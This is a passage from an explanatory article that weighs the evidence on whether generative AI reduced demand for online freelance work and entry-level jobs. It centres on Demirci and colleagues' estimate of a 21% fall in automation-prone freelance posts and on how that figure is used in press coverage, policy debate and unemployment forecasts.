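Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found the same timing in job postings. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reports that in their data, postings fell more for occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet think rising interest rates fit this timing better than AI does.

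Unemployment claims can't settle the argument about young workers, because people who never get a first job usually can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier graduates to start in jobs exposed to AI, and this difference also appeared before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that employment in exposed jobs was falling relative to other work before the release, but they argue that this was a return to normal. Young workers' relative employment in these jobs had boomed early in the pandemic. By November 2022 it was back to about its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen roughly 17 points below that. The decline also continued after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall.

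Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes their estimate. This check is not conclusive, because the sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. The authors acknowledge that the measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

They had conceded more in an earlier reply in February 2026. With further controls, the decline in entry-level employment was not notable until 2024, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 overview from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. So ChatGPT probably did not cause much of the weakness in junior hiring in 2022 and 2023. An effect from 2024 onward is more plausible, because by then the models were better and more companies used them.

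The timing objection also applies to Demirci's freelance study, but with less force. Interest rates started rising about eight months before ChatGPT's release. If higher rates had hurt writing and coding posts more than data entry and video posts, a gap should have begun to open in spring 2022, but the study's tests showed no clear sign of one. Those tests can't rule out a delayed effect, especially since rates kept rising after the release. The result is more doubtful for coding than for writing, because ordinary employers also cut their ads for software developers in 2022 and 2023, perhaps after hiring too many during the pandemic. It is harder to see why higher interest rates would hurt writing in particular. Siddiq and Zhang's finding that exposed freelancers were still losing ground in early 2026 is also evidence against a temporary shock.

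Frank and colleagues also object to using the release date because it marked a jump in public awareness rather than in what AI could do. For freelance work, awareness may matter more, since a small business owner had to hear of chatbots before replacing a copywriter with one.

### Did companies move their money from freelancers to AI?

*Payrolls to Prompts* uses spending data from customers of Ramp, where its author, Ryan Stevens, is director of applied science. *AI's First Substitution* reports that freelance marketplaces' share of these customers' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI providers' share rose from zero to nearly 3%. According to Ramp's *What the jobs report won't show*, 58.5% of the businesses that had used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely by early 2026, up about eight percentage points from the second quarter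 of 2025.

These figures support substitution, but they don't show that AI caused the whole decline. The AI share rose more than five times as much as the marketplace share fell, so most of the AI money can't have come from freelance budgets. The figures start a year before ChatGPT's release, and some businesses would have stopped using freelancers over three years anyway. A business that began paying its freelancers directly would also appear to have stopped using them. SIEPR points out that Ramp's customers lean toward technology firms, so they aren't typical businesses.

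Employees fared differently from freelancers in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, for which Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched Ramp's spending data to workforce records for 21,559 US firms. The firms that spent most on AI increased employment by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount rose 12%. Firms that spent little saw no significant change. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite for junior hiring. These results don't show that AI created the jobs, because fast-growing companies tend to buy more of everything. But they do suggest that freelance spending may also have fallen because growing companies hired employees for work they used to send out.

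### Has the wider market begun to follow?

The freelance pattern has appeared in one area of ordinary employment, the hiring of people in their early twenties for work that AI can automate, though economists still disagree about how much of that is due to AI. The pattern doesn't appear in unemployment. Since 2022, the US unemployment rate has risen 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. Employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly than before, and over the past year, job postings for software developers have increased faster than those for other occupations.

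The nearest evidence on writing, where the freelance losses were largest, comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect for journalists or marketing professionals, although their estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

If companies keep hiring fewer young people for exposed work, the gap should spread to older workers as these cohorts age. Americans aged 26 to 30 may show a first sign of this. In the payroll data, their employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen 5 to 7 points behind that in the least exposed, depending on which firms Brynjolfsson and colleagues include, but only the larger figure is statistically significant.

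## How is the study used in arguments about AI's economic risks?

Demirci has made stronger claims in public than in the working paper she wrote with colleagues. In an interview with the US business news program Marketplace, *Generative AI is impacting jobs across sectors, report finds* (2024), she said that generative AI "is coming for almost all jobs". She also said that in the short term it is replacing workers more than it is helping them, and that people who add AI tools to their skills will have an advantage. In the paper, she and her co-authors wrote that the long-term impact "remains unclear", since AI could also raise productivity and earnings.

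The study can't support a claim about almost all jobs, because its method assumes some jobs are largely unaffected. If ChatGPT had reduced posts for data entry, audio and video work as much as posts for writing and coding, the estimated effect would have been zero.

Her claim about replacement is closer to the evidence, at least for writing. But counting job posts is a much better way to detect replacement than help. If a client uses ChatGPT instead of hiring a copywriter, there is one fewer post, but if a copywriter uses it to finish in half the time, the data doesn't show it. Demirci's evidence of help is that clients now ask for skills such as using ChatGPT in more posts. That number was bound to rise, since nobody could ask for ChatGPT skills before its release. Marketplace puts the number of posts in which clients ask for AI skills in the thousands, and the full dataset has about 1.4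 million posts.

### The comparison with robots

Demirci told the program that when robot adoption in manufacturing rose by 20 percentage points, employment in the industry fell by only about 3%. She compared the sizes of the two effects and concluded that generative AI is "much more far reaching", though she said the comparison is not one-to-one.

The robot figure measures a fall in employment, while the freelance figure measures a relative fall in posts advertising new work. Employment falls much more slowly than hiring, so a 20% fall in posts and a 3% fall in employment could come from shocks of similar size. The robot figure is also tied to a measured rise in robot adoption, whereas Demirci's study has no data on how many clients used ChatGPT.

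Hui and Reshef, who co-wrote the Upwork study, made the same comparison and reached a different conclusion. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they describe their results, 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings, as similar in size to the effects of industrial robots. Their comparison is the better match because contracts and earnings are closer to employment than job posts are.

### Do people who adopt AI do better?

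Demirci's study has no data on which freelancers used AI, so her advice to adopt it needs other support. Fabian Stephany, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, provides some. In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (2026), he reports that freelancers with AI-related skills earn about 40% more than comparable freelancers without them. But people who learn new tools early may also be better at finding clients, so the skills may not account for all of the 40%.

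A freelancer who gains an advantage by adopting AI may lose it once most others adopt it too. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, found that 21 used generative AI in their work, and 13 of those 21 also said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers. One of them, a graphic designer, said that a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI at most 15 minutes, and that many people are losing their jobs as a result. The first designer to work that fast can take on more clients, but once most designers can, clients need fewer designers unless they order many more logos. The sample is small and the study records opinions, but it shows why a freelancer might adopt AI and still expect to lose work.

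### Does the finding support retraining?

Hannane, Demirci and Zhu give their most direct policy advice in *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz reduziert Nachfrage nach Freelance-Arbeit auf Online-Plattformen* (2024), a German-language article in the weekly report of DIW Berlin, an economic research institute. They call for targeted training and retraining in generative AI, which they say is necessary to prepare workers and cushion the fall in demand for freelance work.

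Training can give freelancers new skills, but it doesn't make clients post more jobs. Demirci and colleagues found that bids per post rose 8.6% in automation-prone work. If clients award the same share of posts as before, each bid's chance of success falls by about 8%. A course in AI-assisted writing might help a copywriter win one of the remaining posts, but usually another copywriter would have won it otherwise.

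Retraining would help more if it moved people into work where demand is growing. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand grew for machine learning and chatbot development but fell for beginners in the skills that AI complements. Those beginners would include a copywriter who retrained as a chatbot developer.

Teutloff and Braesemann, who both worked on that study, oppose short-term retraining altogether. In *Resilienz statt Reskilling* ("Resilience instead of reskilling", 2025), they argue that nobody can predict which skills employers will want in five or ten years. AI also tends to affect jobs with similar requirements together, so retraining accountants as financial advisers gains nothing if AI then replaces financial advisers. They would rather teach general abilities such as analytical thinking, make it easier to change occupation, and protect people's incomes while they do so.

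In the Brookings article, Hui and Reshef recommend that governments both invest in reskilling and update labor protections and safety nets, because freelancers often have no unemployment insurance or employer pension. Their results support the safety net more strongly than reskilling. Highly rated freelancers in their data lost at least as much as others, and if years of good reviews didn't protect them, a short course may not either. Income support also doesn't require predicting which skills will last. But clients on these platforms hire worldwide, and a safety net in the United States wouldn't help a freelancer in Bangladesh whose American clients stop posting jobs.

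The case for retraining has some support. Stephany wants the platforms to offer courses and small certificates, and says these have helped people enter online labor markets and earn more. The evidence on retraining in general is mixed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI risks written for governments.

### How the press reports the 21%

News reports often leave out the study's comparison group, manual-intensive work. Fast Company Middle East's *AI is already taking jobs, research shows* reports the result as a 21% reduction in demand for automation-prone freelance jobs. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* includes the comparison.

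Leaving out the comparison with manual-intensive posts understates the raw fall, which was roughly 30%. More importantly, readers don't learn that manual-intensive posts fell too, so they can't see that AI may not explain the whole decline.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT has caused a massive drop in demand for online digital freelancers* adds to the confusion by listing a 21% fall for writing, software and app development beside a 13% fall for data entry and social media post-production. The 21% is already measured relative to the manual group, whose own decline was close to 13%. A reader would conclude that the two kinds of work differed by only eight percentage points.

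Zhu, Demirci's co-author, takes a more hopeful view, writing in an article for Imperial that there will be "winners as well as losers" and that new jobs emerge whenever technology displaces old ones. The claim about new jobs is based on history, because the study was not designed to count them.

### How researchers and official reports use it

Stephany explains the pattern by arguing that AI displaces commodified work first, meaning narrow tasks that a client can describe clearly and compare easily, such as a basic translation. He thinks a legal translator is safer because the client is also paying for knowledge of the law and of the consequences of a wrong phrase. He treats the platforms as an early warning for offices, where junior staff do many similar tasks. He cites a fall of up to 30% in demand for freelance writers, which matches Demirci's result for writing, though he doesn't name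 the study.

Liu and Teutloff found larger falls in low-budget work and short jobs, which partly supports him. But if AI affected only simple work, the best freelancers on Upwork should have been safer, and they weren't.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, cite Demirci's paper as background to a different question: what happens when the freelancers themselves are AI systems? They built a simulated platform on which AI agents either bid for jobs or spend a round training. In the standard version, the platform scores each bid by

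score = reputation^0.6 × (price ÷ budget)^−0.4

and then adds some random variation. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 that competes with one at 0.8 must therefore bid about 35% less to get the same score (0.75^1.5 = 0.65). When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut each other, and average winning bids late in the simulation fell from 71% of the budget to 61%. Agents that could take several jobs at once also concentrated the work in fewer hands, especially when the jobs were all alike.

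No people compete in this simulation, and its authors say it is not a predictive model. It doesn't confirm Demirci's result, but it describes another way for freelancers to lose work, in which a client still posts a job and an AI agent wins it. Her study covers clients who stop posting, and her data from 2023 could not include jobs lost to AI agents.

Official reports make less use of the study. DIW Berlin cites the authors' German article in a footnote to a 2026 weekly report, but Hannane works there. The labor market section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on the studies by Hui and by Teutloff and does not cite Demirci's. It states that writing jobs on one platform declined by 2%. That is Hui's estimate of the decline per freelancer, and the study's other results imply that the total number of writing jobs fell by about 14%. Governments that rely on the report therefore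 get one of the lowest figures in this literature, mislabeled as the decline in total jobs.

### From freelance posts to 20% unemployment

The best-known warning about AI and jobs comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. SIEPR summarizes it as a prediction that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20%. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, reports a narrower claim that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, also limits the warning to entry-level work.

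The difference is large. Suppose a labor force of 100 people has 5 unemployed and 40 in white-collar jobs, 10 of them entry-level. If AI eliminates half of the entry-level jobs and nobody finds other work, unemployment rises to 10%. If it eliminates half of all 40 white-collar jobs, unemployment rises to 25%. The narrower forecast could still lead to 20% if each year's graduates joined those who had failed to find work the year before, or if lower spending by the unemployed cost other people their jobs.

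Demirci's finding is consistent with an early stage of this. To get from there to the forecast, one also has to accept that:

- AI did the work behind the missing posts. Some clients may have dropped the project or hired someone directly.
- Fewer posts mean a similar loss of paid work. In Liu's data, posts fell 20% but completed jobs fell 10%.
- AI can replace whole jobs. Employers would have to automate most of what a junior employee does, or divide the rest among fewer people.
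- The losses spread to most office work. When Demirci and colleagues tested five job types they had left out, including legal and accounting work, they found no relative fall.
- Companies adopt AI widely within about five years. SIEPR reports that about 20% of US firms use it by the Census Bureau's measure, and that most adopters use it narrowly.
- Cheaper work doesn't create enough new demand. Total posts on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied rose in the year after ChatGPT's release.
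- People who lose their jobs, or never get a first one, stay out of work for long enough to raise unemployment to 20%.

Some of these forecasts may well come true, but the freelance data can't show that they will. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presents this as a refutation of Amodei's forecast, but that forecast was about the next few years. Anthropic has since set out three levels of disruption for US jobs. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, takes from them a possible loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years.

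### The first eight months are not a ceiling

The 21% figure also shouldn't be treated as the upper limit of AI's effect on freelance work. The study covers the first eight months of ChatGPT, when many clients were still finding out what it could do, and Demirci called the result "just the earlier response of the markets". SIEPR describes the models of 2022 as very limited. Posts from 2023 also can't show whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people, which is the question behind much of the disagreement among economists, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

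Later data point to further losses in writing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares how people used ChatGPT in late 2025 with changes in the mix of posts on Upwork. Content writing was prominent in ChatGPT use, and its posts declined sharply. Because the comparison starts in the first half of 2023, this decline came on top of most of the fall that Demirci measured. The same study shows that heavy ChatGPT use doesn't always mean less freelance work. Six categories, or 9.5% of the total, gained share on Upwork despite relatively high ChatGPT use.

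Repeating Demirci's study today might miss a larger effect. AI has also improved at video, audio and data entry, so the comparison group of manual-intensive posts no longer approximates work unaffected by AI. Suppose AI had now reduced automation-prone posts by 50% and manual-intensive posts by 40%. The study's method would give a relative fall of 17% (1 − 0.50 ÷ 0.60), less than the original 21%, even though both groups would have lost far more work.
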